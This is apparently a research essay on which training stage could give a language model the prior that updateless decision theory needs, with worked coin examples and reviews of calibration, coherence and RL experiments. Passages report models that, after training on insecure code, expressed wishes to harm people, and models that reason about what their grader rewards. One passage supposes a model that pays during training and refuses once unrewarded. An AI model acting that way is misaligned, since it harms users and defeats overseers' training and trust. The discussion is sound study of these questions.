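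They put this in words, but it amounts to Bayes' rule applied to characters. For a character c, a prompt x and a response y,

$$P(c\mid x,y)\propto P(c)\,P(y\mid x,c)$$

Suppose the Assistant starts with a 95% chance of being a conscientious programmer and a 5% chance of being a saboteur (all numbers here are invented). When asked for ordinary code, the programmer would leave a security hole 2% of the time and the saboteur 60% of the time. One training example of insecure code then raises the probability of the saboteur from 5% to 61%. If the user had asked for insecure code, and both characters would have supplied it, the example would not change the probabilities.

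Experiments have found both effects. Models trained to write insecure code later expressed a wish to harm people in conversations unrelated to code. This did not happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. In another experiment, training a model to use archaic names for birds led it to say that the United States has 38 states, as a nineteenth-century writer might.

Evidence also comes from inside the networks. One team found a feature (a pattern of internal activity) that strongly controls this kind of misbehaviour in a tuned model and is also active on quotations from morally dubious characters in the pretraining text. Another team found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters, and this direction is also present in the base models.

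If pretraining supplies a prior over characters, then changing the pretraining text should change the finished assistant. Tice and colleagues (2026), cited by Marks and colleagues, found that adding more descriptions of AI systems behaving badly made the assistant behave worse after fine-tuning, while adding more descriptions of good behaviour made it behave better. This is the best evidence that something in the base model acts as a prior on which fine-tuning operates.

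Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their account is. Fine-tuning creates some new internal features, and current methods may be better at finding those that existed before it. The researchers also leave open whether some of a model's goal-directed behaviour comes from outside any character.

Even if the account is complete, it supplies probabilities for which character the Assistant is, while Omega's problem requires probabilities for how a coin landed. A base model can write a character who knows that coin A landed tails as easily as one who has never heard of the toss. On this view, fine-tuning selects the Assistant's beliefs along with its aims. The network went through earlier stages of training, but the character has no earlier beliefs except those its story implies, so it is unclear whose prior an updateless Assistant would return to.

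### An earlier prior than the base model

The base model is the product of an enormous amount of evidence, so the only state prior to all evidence is the random initial weights. The random draw of these weights gives a distribution over the functions a network might compute, and the learning rule determines which of those functions training reaches. On this view, initialisation and the learning rule together make up the real prior, and pretraining is an update on it.

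For that to be right, adjusting the weights step by step would have to work like conditioning on the text. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) discusses experiments in which small trained networks come close to exact Bayesian predictions on controlled tasks. The paper points out that these results concern the trained networks' predictions and do not show that the training was a Bayesian update over weights.

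Another problem with using an untrained network's prior is that it typically gives every token about the same probability. The network would give "heads" and "tails" even odds whether a coin was fair or had two heads.

A defender of the base model can reply that a prior only has to come before the evidence in question, and the base model comes before everything the model learns in fine-tuning and in conversation. This avoids Aumann's regress to empty shells, but a model acting from this prior would refuse to pay for coin A, because the base model already encodes that it landed tails. If the reason for being updateless is that paying was a good policy before the toss, that reason applies to coin A as much as to coin B, and so far the only reason to stop at the base model is convenience.

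### Odds on text and odds on facts

The base model's probabilities are about text, and text is a biased record of the world. People write about plane crashes far more often than about safe landings, and authors may mention heads more often than coins land heads. A model that predicted their writing perfectly would get the odds of crashes and of heads wrong.

The bias need not matter when the model is continuing certain documents, such as a list of questions with correct answers, where predicting the text is the same as predicting the fact. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025), Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues tested whether base models are *calibrated* in this setting, meaning that the answers they give with 70% confidence, for example, are right 70% of the time. They put five worked examples in the prompt, drew 50 responses to each question and grouped the responses that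 meant the same thing. They took the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 such evaluations, using four sets of trivia and mathematics questions and models with half a billion to 72 billion parameters. Nearly all the base models, including the small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Their explanation is that pretraining should remove miscalibration that is easy to correct. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time, lowering its confidence would improve its predictions, so pretraining should lower it. This explanation applies only if the model can predict its own answer. When base models reasoned step by step about mathematics, they usually reached the right answer but were underconfident.

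Fine-tuning often worsens calibration. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) compared seven base models with their instruction-tuned versions on a hard multiple-choice test. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was higher in all seven tuned versions.

| Model | Error, base | Error, tuned | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.02 | 0.64 | 27.9% | 29.8% |
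| Gemma-3-12B | 0.02 | 0.53 | 42.4% | 39.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.04 | 0.48 | 49.4% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.45 | 43.6% | 43.1% |

The kind of training affects calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model and found that the version trained by imitation stayed much better calibrated than the one trained further on preferences between pairs of answers. The damage can also be reversed. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), further imitation training on a model that had been through reinforcement learning reduced its calibration error to 0.034. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested tuned models only in the chat format, so the format may account for part of the effect. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), tuned models are markedly more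 confident in an answer that appears as their own than in the same answer from a user.

The formula from Korbak and colleagues suggests why reinforcement learning would have this effect even when the reward is for being right. Take a kind of question on which the base model gives A probability 0.8, and suppose A is indeed correct 80% of the time. A correct answer earns 1 and β is 0.5, as before. The expected reward is then 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and the reweighted probability of A is

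$$\frac{0.8\,e^{1.6}}{0.8\,e^{1.6}+0.2\,e^{0.4}}\approx 0.93$$

The model was calibrated before fine-tuning and became overconfident even though its reward was accurate. So if fine-tuning is an update, it is not always an update on evidence about the question, which is a reason to take odds from the base model if you want sensible ones.

Calibration can't settle which stage of training is the prior. A model that has read about coin A's toss and gives tails 99% can be perfectly calibrated, and so can a model that has never heard of the toss and gives 50%. Calibration measures how well a model's beliefs match the world given the information it has, whereas choosing a prior means deciding how much information those beliefs should include.

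### Whether there is a single distribution

A prior is a single distribution from which later beliefs follow by conditioning, so a model could give good odds on individual questions without having one. Researchers can test for some consequences of having a prior without knowing what the prior is.

One of them is the *martingale property*, which means that an agent's present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. Suppose someone has seen Aumann's coin of unknown bias land heads once and gives the next toss a 2/3 chance of heads. They would raise this to 3/4 after another head and lower it to 1/2 after a tail. The average, weighted by how likely they think each result is, is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. If the average were different, they could change their mind merely by imagining more tosses.

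Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, had language models do something like this. They showed each model 50 results from a coin that landed heads 30%, 50% or 70% of the time, let it continue the sequence, and checked whether its predictions drifted compared with a Bayesian reasoner's. Over 25 further tosses most models passed, with GPT-4 the main exception. Failures were more common over 100 tosses, and with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. Falck and colleagues concluded that learning from a prompt is not Bayesian. They also found that the older GPT-3 did better on the coins than its instruction-tuned successors, which fits the idea that fine-tuning makes a model's predictions less coherent than they were after pretraining.

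Later work has been more favorable to the models. Language models are often influenced by the order of the examples, which a Bayesian who thinks the order is irrelevant would ignore. But in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025) argue that one should ask how much this reduces predictive accuracy. They found that models' predictions were closer to a Bayesian's than to those of a reasoner who simply copies the observed frequencies, especially when there were few examples.

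Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. They had the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly within one prompt, and computed its exact probabilities each time. The probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Beginning the list of answers with five from separate runs removed most of the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to match its early predictions to its later ones.

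Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures cast doubt on their view that the settled probabilities are the model's true belief, which it cannot reach immediately. On a set of commonsense questions, the model scored 78% when it answered once, but the probabilities it settled on without the starter answers scored only 50%. They acknowledge that a model can pass the martingale test and still be badly calibrated.

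The test also provides almost no evidence about which prior a model has. In one of their coin experiments, Falck and colleagues changed the reference reasoner's prior, and the range of passing scores moved by about one part in ten thousand. After 50 tosses the data far outweigh the prior, so a model that passes behaves as if it had some prior, but it could pass with nearly any prior.

An updateless agent's probabilities must be coherent across prompts as well as within one, because its policy covers every conversation it might find itself in, and its copies can follow the same policy only if they all evaluate it by the same distribution. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested something close to this in *From Prompts to Posteriors*. They asked three models for probabilities of related future events and looked for *Dutch books*, sets of bets that an agent would accept at its own odds and that together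 lose money whatever happens. For example, an agent that gives 0.6 to an event and 0.5 to its opposite will pay $1.10 for two tickets, exactly one of which pays $1.

When each question was asked in a separate conversation, the answers allowed a Dutch book more than half the time for almost every combination of model and rule of probability. When all the questions were asked in one conversation, this happened in 10% of the scenarios for Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one of 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models evidently can apply the rules when their earlier answers are in the same conversation. But they seem to lack a common set of probabilities that every conversation draws on, and a prior for policies would have to be such a set.

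Filbry and colleagues also tested updating. In one task, a model had to identify an invented protein from a series of measurements, starting from a prior that the researchers wrote into the prompt. Models without step-by-step reasoning ended up giving the right answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal Bayesian would. With reasoning, Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal on the simpler version, and Gemini 2.5 Pro matched it on a harder one once it could run code. Because the researchers supplied the prior, the task doesn't test what prior a model gets from pretraining. The results do suggest a workaround, which is to write the intended prior into the prompt and have the model reason from it.

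### Recovering a prior from a chain of guesses

Psychologists have a method for measuring people's priors, and researchers have adapted it to language models. One person sees some data and guesses its hidden cause. The experimenter generates new data from that guess, shows it to the next person, and repeats this many times. Griffiths and Kalish proved in 2007 that if everyone in the chain is a Bayesian with the same prior, the distribution of guesses eventually matches that prior, whatever data the chain began with.

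For example, a coin may be biased towards heads, landing heads three times in four, or equally strongly towards tails. The guessers' prior gives the heads-biased coin 80%. Each guesser sees one toss of the type of coin the previous guesser chose, then picks a type at random, in proportion to its probability given the toss. They pick the heads-biased coin 92% of the time after heads and 57% of the time after tails. If the chain starts from a tails-biased coin, the chance that a guesser picks the heads-biased coin is 66% for the first guess, 78% for the second and 80% for the third, and it stays at 80% after that. This matches the prior, so the experimenter can learn the prior from the guesses without asking anyone for it.

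*Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) applied the method to language models by feeding a model's own guesses into its next prompts. According to *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025), the 2024 paper elicited priors for causal strengths, proportions and everyday quantities.

One weakness of the method, discussed in the 2025 paper, is that a model may choose its answers deterministically. In the coin example, a guesser who always named the more probable type would say "heads-biased" after either result, since that type still has a 57% chance after tails. The chain would end at 100% "heads-biased", and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the guesser had never considered the other type. Overconfident tuned models are likely to answer almost this deterministically. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) adds that chains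 of non-Bayesian learners show similar dynamics, so a chain that settles does not prove that the learner had a prior.

The chain of answers comes closer than the other tests to identifying a particular prior, but that prior belongs to the model that produced the answers. To learn the base model's prior, an experimenter has to run the chain on the base model rather than on the finished assistant.

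### Borrowing utilities from a later stage

The updateless rule also needs utilities, and the base model has none. It can write characters who want money and others who have renounced it, without preferring either outcome. The base model outputs its probabilities directly, so Gilboa's objection that probabilities cannot be derived without preferences matters less here than it did for Aumann's empty shells.

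A natural repair is to take the probabilities from the base model and the utilities from the finished one, and compare policies by

$$\sum_w P_{\text{base}}(w\mid\pi)\,U_{\text{tuned}}(w)$$

The updateless rule allows this, but it requires that a model's beliefs can be separated from its aims, so that the probabilities don't change when utilities are introduced. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models keep the two separate.

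They drew 200 cases from 20 datasets in areas such as medicine, finance and education, and described each in prose, such as a student who has failed most of their courses. They first asked a model for the probability of an event, such as the student dropping out, and averaged five answers. In a new conversation, they gave the model the same evidence with a decision and its costs, and asked for a probability and an action. If unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, the model should intervene whenever it thinks the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. With five sets of costs and eight ways of describing them, each method of prompting required 16,000 prompts.

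The evidence never changed, so the probabilities should not have changed. But when six instruction-tuned Gemma and Qwen models answered directly, their probabilities typically moved by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would explain. Between a quarter and a half of the direct decisions also contradicted the probability the model had just stated. These faults are separate, because an agent can act faithfully on beliefs that break the rules of probability, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out, and it can also hold coherent beliefs and ignore them.

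Shifts of this size could reverse an updateless agent's choice. In MBlume's marble problem, if a model gives red a 60% probability from the evidence alone but 40% once it sees the stakes, it should pay according to the first probability and refuse according to the second. Such a model would be reasoning from a different prior in each problem.

Yamin and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on their own earlier probabilities, paired with the actions those probabilities implied. For models that answered directly, the shift fell to between 0.02 and 0.12. It stayed in that range in subject areas absent from the training, although it was two to three times larger there than in familiar ones. The decisions also improved, but less reliably. When the costs were described in a way not used in training, 16% to 43% of direct decisions still contradicted the stated probability. Because the training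 aimed at consistency, a model that started with inaccurate probabilities would learn to keep them.

All six models had already been instruction-tuned, so we cannot tell from the experiment whether pretraining or later training caused the instability. But further fine-tuning produced beliefs steady enough to serve as a prior.

Fine-tuning can also supply the beliefs themselves. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied models that recommend flights to a traveller whose tastes they must infer from earlier choices. Before fine-tuning, the model agreed with an ideal Bayesian assistant about as often as chance would predict. A copy trained on the traveller's true choices reached 69% agreement, while a copy trained on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes, reached 84%.

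Estimates of the traveller's tastes could be read from the middle layers of both tuned models, more accurately in the second. The starting model showed no sign of them. The prior the model used in this task came from the assistant it had learned to imitate, whatever pretraining had taught it about travellers.

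## Whether fine-tuning has already chosen the policy

The proposals so far require a finished model to hold a prior and reason from it. Reinforcement learning may make this unnecessary, because the training procedure compares policies. Developers run the model through many episodes, each one a complete task, and adjust the weights towards whatever earns more reward on average. When a user later types a prompt, the weights already determine how likely each response is, and the developers arrived at those weights without knowing what this user would type. If that counts as an updateless choice, the model can carry it out without holding a prior.

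### An average over episodes

Write D(e) for the share of training episodes that are of type e, τ for the full record of what the model sees and does in an episode, and R for the reward. Leaving aside any penalty for moving away from the base model, training aims to maximise

$$J(\pi)=\sum_{e}D(e)\sum_{\tau}P(\tau\mid\pi,e)\,R(e,\tau)$$

This has the same form as the updateless agent's expected utility. An episode type and a record form a small world, D(e)P(τ|π,e) is the probability of that world, and reward takes the place of utility. D therefore acts as the prior. The policy can respond to anything the model observes, but its score is its average reward over all episodes, including those that a given observation rules out.

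*What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?* (Wu, Wang and Yao, October 2026) uses an objective of this kind to study agents that gather their own evidence. It doesn't discuss updatelessness, so treating D as a prior goes beyond the paper. In its tasks, a model has to name a hidden target. The model can first call tools that return noisy readings, but each call reduces the reward for a correct answer. The odds, the tools' accuracy and the size of this reduction vary from task to task, and the prompt states them all. The tasks are small enough that the researchers could compute the Bayes-optimal plan exactly.

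Of four candidate strategies, the Bayes-optimal plan most closely matched the choices of small networks trained on these tasks with a reward for the final outcome. Networks rewarded for immediate progress at each step came closest to a rule that looks only one call ahead.

A made-up case shows how these strategies differ. Suppose the target is A with probability 80% and B otherwise, and a tool identifies it correctly 75% of the time. After one reading of B, A is still the better guess, at 57%. Since a single reading can't change the answer, the one-step rule gives it no value and leads to answering A at once, which is right 80% of the time. If readings take little effort, a better plan is to take one, take another if the first is B, and answer B only if both are B. This plan is right 86% of the time.

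Wu and colleagues also varied how much credit each step received for later progress, on a scale from 0 to 1. As the credit rose from 0.5 to 0.7, the trained networks went from mostly matching the one-step rule to mostly matching the optimal plan. They found the same contrast between outcome and step rewards when they fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on tasks written in ordinary prose, and the contrast persisted when they reworded the tasks.

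The study supports the idea that rewarding outcomes selects a policy for the whole episode. But its tasks can't distinguish an updateless agent from an updateful one, because nothing in them predicts what the model will do, so the plan that is best beforehand is also best at every step. The optimal plan also uses a prior given in the prompt, so training taught the models to use a prior they were given rather than to supply their own.

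### Training a model on coin C

Updateless and updateful agents do act differently on coin C, whose result the model learns only from its prompt. To train a model on Omega's game, developers need an environment that can predict the model. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a practical way to build one. The environment keeps a copy of the agent, trains it the same way as the real agent, and runs it on a history that never happened. In an episode where coin C lands heads, the environment would run the copy on a prompt reporting tails and award $10,000 if the copy pays.

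Let h be the share of episodes in which the coin lands heads, and p the probability that the model pays when told of tails. Then

$$J=10{,}000\,h\,p-100\,(1-h)\,p=(10{,}100\,h-100)\,p$$

This is the value of paying from earlier, with the share of heads episodes in place of the prior probability of heads. If half the episodes are heads, J is 4,950p, so always paying is best. If every training coin landed tails, J would be −100p and refusing would be best.

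Varying the coin isn't enough, however. A standard algorithm samples an action and makes it more probable if its reward beats the average. In tails episodes, paying costs $100, so paying becomes less probable. In heads episodes the $10,000 does arrive, but the copy earned it in a separate run, and the algorithm credits whatever the model did after seeing heads. With half heads, the effect of p on the objective has two parts:

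$$\frac{dJ}{dp}=\underbrace{-50}_{\text{through the model's own action}}+\underbrace{5{,}000}_{\text{through the prediction}}$$

The standard algorithm estimates only the first part. It teaches the model to refuse, even though J is highest when the model always pays.

Developers could fix this by making the reward count both outcomes. Whenever the model pays on tails, they would score it +$4,950, the average over heads and tails, and they would score refusing at zero. The algorithm would then reinforce paying. But the developers would have done the updateless calculation themselves, using their own odds for the coin. Oesterheld (2019) analyses agents that try to maximise a score from an overseer, who computes the expected utility of what the agent did. Oesterheld works out when the agent's own decision theory describes its behaviour and when the overseer's does, as it would here.

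### What earlier theory predicted

Researchers knew about the gap between the best policy and the one an algorithm learns before anyone looked for it in language models. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies environments whose rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In one example, a self-driving car does better on any single day by driving carefully, but once other drivers know that this type of car never takes risks, they cut it off.

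They considered learners that keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. If such a learner settles on a policy while still trying every action now and then, the policy must be *ratifiable*, meaning that every action it takes is the best one available under that policy. The best policy overall may not be ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an open box holds 5 units, and a predictor puts 10 units in a closed box with the same probability that the agent takes only the closed box. Always taking only the closed box averages 10 units, and always taking both averages 5. But under any policy, taking both boxes on a given occasion earns 5 more than taking only the closed one, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy.

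A learner that stops exploring can keep taking one box because it never finds out what taking both would earn. Bell and colleagues also proved that in some environments a learner never settles on any policy. They left policy-gradient methods, which developers mostly use on language models, for later work.

### Kimi K2.6 against its own copy

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an August 2026 experiment that used one of these methods. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 32 games against a copy of itself with the same weights and prompt. In the basic game, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. In some versions, the lone defector gets 10 points instead of 2.

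The prompts presented the game as other situations. In one, two stallholders chose whether to hold or cut their prices. In another, the model had to give a word and was scored only on whether the word began with a vowel. No prompt mentioned prisoners or decision theory, but Kimi still reliably recognised the game.

For each prompt, the researchers sampled 16 responses. They graded each response by the average number of points its choice would earn against the other 15. Training then made responses graded above the group's average more probable and those graded below it less probable.

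Suppose that 8 responses cooperate and 8 defect. Each cooperator meets 7 other cooperators and 8 defectors, and each defector meets 8 cooperators and 7 other defectors, so their grades are

$$\text{cooperator: }\frac{7\times 1+8\times(-1)}{15}=-\frac{1}{15}\qquad \text{defector: }\frac{8\times 2+7\times 0}{15}=\frac{16}{15}$$

The group's average is ½, so training makes defecting more probable. Other mixtures give the same result.

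| Cooperators among the 16 | Cooperator's grade | Defector's grade | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13/15 | 30/15 | 15/16 |
| 8 | −1/15 | 16/15 | 1/2 |
| 1 | −15/15 | 2/15 | 1/16 |

A defector's grade is always 17/15 points higher than a cooperator's, so training pushes towards defection at every mixture of the two. Yet the group's average grade equals the share that cooperate, so the copies would each earn 1 point if they all cooperated and nothing if they all defected. When all 16 responses make the same choice, the weights don't change. But a policy that cooperates 99% of the time will eventually produce a defector, and training will reinforce the defection.

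One commenter argued that if average reward falls during training, something must have gone badly wrong. Others replied that standard algorithms do this when copies of a policy play each other. Each update improves the policy against an opponent the algorithm holds fixed, and the final Kimi would outscore the original against the same opponent.

Holding the opponent fixed also explains why the outcome looks like CDT. An EDT agent cooperates with its copy only if its own choice is good evidence of the copy's. How good the evidence is depends on the agent's prior over its own rate of cooperation. If it thinks that it either always or never cooperates, and doesn't know which, cooperating is worth 1 and defecting 0. If it thinks every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, choosing to cooperate raises its estimate of the rate only to 2/3, and choosing to defect lowers it only to 1/3, so cooperating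 is worth 1/3 and defecting 2/3. An agent that knows its rate exactly learns nothing from its choice, so it defects. The training algorithm is in much the same position as this last agent, because all 16 responses come from the same weights and so share the same rate.

The researchers trained Kimi for 70 steps, until its behaviour converged. They then asked it 1,000 times which decision theory is correct, and it named CDT 3.4 times as often as before training. They also asked it 130 questions about attitudes from DTBench, a decision theory benchmark. 24 of its answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Only 3 of those 24 concerned prisoner's dilemmas against copies, while 7 involved a predictor and 8 several parties. So training on one kind of game changed what Kimi endorsed in other kinds.

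The change was uneven. Before training, Kimi never agreed that cooperating with a copy is irrational, and afterwards it agreed 18 times out of 20. But the researchers also asked whether LessWrong, where many users favour cooperating, recommends irrational behaviour in this game. Kimi said no all 20 times, both before and after training, and tended to agree with the forum by the end of its reasoning.

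The researchers stress that they showed only that the effect is possible, in a simple set-up designed to make it easy to observe. They think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on games this close to the prisoner's dilemma. In ordinary training with several agents, the pressure towards CDT may be much weaker and noisier, though there may also be far more of that training. Later training for some other decision theory might easily override the effect. One commenter doubted that such answers reveal a model's preferences, since a model may be giving the answers it expects users to want.

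DTBench doesn't measure updatelessness, so the experiment bears on coin C only indirectly. It is relevant mainly because, as in Omega's game, the algorithm left out the policy's effect on how others treat the agent.

Other ways of assigning credit would include that effect. Developers can give every copy the team's total reward, which reinforces cooperation. They can also use evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and keep the changes that score well. This method compares whole policies, so in Omega's game, weights that make paying more likely would score better. A model that already chooses policies could also resist the pressure. If Kimi always followed the policy it would want all its copies to follow, it would always cooperate in the basic game, and training would have no defections to reinforce. This protection fails if exploiting a cooperator earns 4 points,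 because the best shared policy is then to cooperate 75% of the time, and training would reinforce the defections in the other 25%.

### Behaviour in training and the theory behind it

A model rewarded in training for behaving as CDT recommends may still be following some other theory. Mallen, in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, accepts this in general but makes an exception for models that care only about reward in the current episode. If such a model gave up some reward now because its choice was evidence about reward in other episodes, training would remove that tendency. The model would have no reason to hide the tendency in order to preserve it, because it doesn't care what happens after the episode. Mallen therefore expects such models to follow CDT outside training as well, at least until they have reflected on it at length.

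It is unclear how many models are like this. OpenAI reports that versions of several leading models, saved during training, reason explicitly about what their grader will reward. But OpenAI's definition of reward-seeking also covers models that seek approval to protect some further goal, and Mallen's argument doesn't apply to those.

A reader replied to Mallen that the decision theory lies partly in how developers allocate reward, since rewarding each copy when the others do well produces a cooperative policy. Mallen answered that this only changes the incentives, and that the model would still reason causally but now have a reason to cooperate. If Mallen is right, a model trained with the corrected reward for coin C might pay Omega during training and refuse once nobody was awarding it $4,950 for paying.

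### A causal reasoner that might be a simulation

A causal reasoner can have its own reason to pay if it isn't sure where it is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, begin with Newcomb's problem, with $1,000 in the open box and a possible $1 million in the closed one. Suppose the agent thinks there is an even chance that it is a simulation the predictor is running to make its prediction. If it is, taking one box causes the predictor to fill the closed box. If it isn't, taking one box forgoes $1,000. One box is then better by

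½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500

The paper examines when beliefs of this sort lead CDT to the policy with the highest *ex ante* expected utility, meaning the one that looks best before the agent is in any particular situation. The basic rule for forming such beliefs is *generalised thirding*, in which the agent gives each place it might be a probability proportional to the number of times it expects to face the decision there. For instance, if a predictor simulates the agent only when a fair coin lands tails, the agent expects to decide once outside the simulation and an average of 0.5 times inside it, so it gives being simulated a probability of 1/3.

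Earlier work showed that the ex ante best policy is always ratifiable for a causal reasoner with these beliefs when every prediction comes from simulations that choose exactly as the agent does. Cooper and colleagues extend the result to cases where others resemble the agent more loosely, treating the others' behaviour as a function of the agent's probability of choosing each action. Some number of simulations reproduces this function exactly if it has a suitable polynomial form, and simulations can approximate it as closely as desired if it is only continuous. If the function is differentiable, a further version of the rule handles it directly.

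In one of their examples, Dorothea decides whether to cooperate with her twin Theodora or defect. Theodora faces the same choice twice and forgets the first time. Dorothea gains 2 if she defects, and she gains 3 if Theodora cooperates both times. Each time, Theodora behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. There are then six simulated Dorotheas and one real one, so Dorothea gives herself a 6/7 chance of being simulated.

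Three policies are then ratifiable: cooperating 88% of the time, which is the best policy available and is worth about 2.19; never cooperating, which is worth 2.08; and cooperating 36% of the time, which is worth 1.68 and is the worst policy of all. A causal reasoner with the right beliefs can therefore endorse the best policy, but may settle on a worse one. The results also assume that the agent and those who resemble it randomise independently each time they act. If others' behaviour jumps abruptly as the agent's policy changes, there are cases where no reasonable beliefs about location would lead a causal reasoner to endorse the best policy.

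The same reasoning applies to coin C. A model that reads "tails" may be Omega's simulation, which runs only if the coin landed heads, so its probability of being simulated is h, the probability it gave heads beforehand. Paying is then worth the same to the model as to an updateless agent. This approach gives a causal reasoner a way to keep using a prior after reading the prompt, but it doesn't supply the missing prior, since the model still needs a value for h.

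Developers could build this idea into training by treating the copy's run as a separate episode and rewarding it with the $10,000. With equal numbers of heads and tails, half of the runs in which the model reads "tails" would then be simulations. Paying would earn $4,950 on average, so a standard algorithm would reinforce it.

### Odds that nobody believes

One objection to treating D as the prior is that the model doesn't believe it, and the developers may not either. Developers choose the mix of episodes so that the model learns well. For example, they might include many emergencies to give it practice, even though the model knows from pretraining that emergencies are rare.

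D is also hard to separate from the rewards, because the objective depends only on their product. Suppose that coin C lands heads in one episode out of eleven and the prize is $100,000. The expected gain from paying is then 100 times the expected cost, the same ratio as with even odds and a $10,000 prize. Both training runs favour the same policy, so we can't infer from the finished model's behaviour which odds the developers used.

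A defender can reply that the model doesn't need to believe D as long as it follows the policy that D selected, but this works only if the model applies what it learned without recalculating the answer. Suppose that developers train a model to pay in cases where the coin is fair, and a user then tells it that this coin had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of heads. At those odds, paying has an expected value of −$89.90 even before the flip, so an updateless agent that knew the odds at its starting point would refuse. A model that learned the habit of paying Omega would still pay, while one that learned to do the calculation would refuse, even though both would have earned the same reward in training.

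### Situations that training did not cover

Users also bring situations that no training episode contained. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, by Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI, starts from the problem that alignment has to generalise beyond the tasks and domains a model saw in training. The training objective doesn't score responses to observations that never occur in training, so two sets of weights can score equally well on every episode and still respond differently to a new prompt. The model's response to such a prompt depends on how its training generalises, and the Kimi results suggest that merely mentioning a web forum can change that response.

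Coins A and B, whose results the model learned during training, are cases of this kind. Unless the developers construct alternative histories, both coins are tails in every later episode, and paying for either one only loses $100. Even if the reward is corrected to count both outcomes, training on the usual mix of episodes could teach the model to pay only for coin C, which is the policy of an agent whose starting point is the deployed weights.

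## Starting at deployment, at the moment of commitment, or not at all

An agent can be updateless without searching its past for a prior. When it first sees the value of commitment, it can choose the best policy according to the beliefs it has then, and keep to that policy from then on. This is the latest starting point from which it can bind itself, and even an updateful agent can accept the argument for it. A commenter on Abram Demski's post *Two Types of Updatelessness* notes that, under ordinary expected utility theory, an agent should accept an offer to turn itself today into something that will pay Omega tomorrow.

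The argument supports something weaker than the full updatelessness that the commenter infers from it. An agent that binds itself today compares policies using the beliefs it has today, so a finished model that accepted the argument would pay only for coin C. It would need some other reason to act on the base model's odds, because it never chose those odds and now expects only to lose money by following them.

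### Time 0 for a deployed model

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call the perspective from which an agent decides to go updateless "time 0". In their example, this is what the agent believes at the beginning of a single game. They don't discuss language models, but a deployed model has at least three candidates for time 0: the release of its weights, the start of a conversation (after the operator's instructions and before the user's first message), and a moment in the conversation when the model reflects on how to choose.

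The model isn't running at release. For it to be updateless from that point, either the developers have to train the policy into it beforehand, or it has to work out later what it would have believed before any conversation. The start of a conversation is much the same, since a chat model normally writes nothing until the user has sent a message. The model itself weighs the decision only during reflection, and then the order of the messages matters. It can commit before learning the result of the toss if the user explains Omega's game in one message and reports the result in the next, but not if the first message includes both.

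The verdict also depends on the model's decision theory, because a CDT agent, unlike an EDT agent, won't commit once Omega has copied it. The verdicts for coin C are as follows, assuming that Omega predicts by running the finished model and that the model doesn't suspect it is the copy.

| Time 0 | EDT model | CDT model |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the weights | Pay | Pay |
| Start of the conversation | Pay | Pay only if Omega has yet to copy it |
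| Reflection before the result arrives | Pay | Pay only if Omega has yet to copy it |
| Reflection after the result arrives | Refuse | Refuse |

If the operator's instructions had reported the toss, a model updateless from release would still pay, but one updateless only from the start of the conversation would refuse. "Deployment" is therefore too vague a starting point unless someone also specifies which parts of the prompt come after it.

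### Who gains from the commitment

*Two Types of Updatelessness* separates cases by who benefits. In what Demski calls "all-upside" cases, the agent that acts updatelessly is better off. One example is Agent Simulates Predictor, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has enough computing power to work out what the predictor predicted, while the predictor can reason about the agent only in general terms. An agent that works out the prediction first will take both boxes whatever it finds. The predictor can foresee this, so it leaves the closed box empty. If the agent instead decides to take only the closed box before working out the prediction, it gets the million dollars.

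The counterfactual mugging is a "mixed-upside" case. The agent that pays gets nothing in return, and the gain goes to a possible self that it no longer believes exists. Demski calls the claim that paying has a higher expected value "quite subjective" because it depends entirely on the prior.

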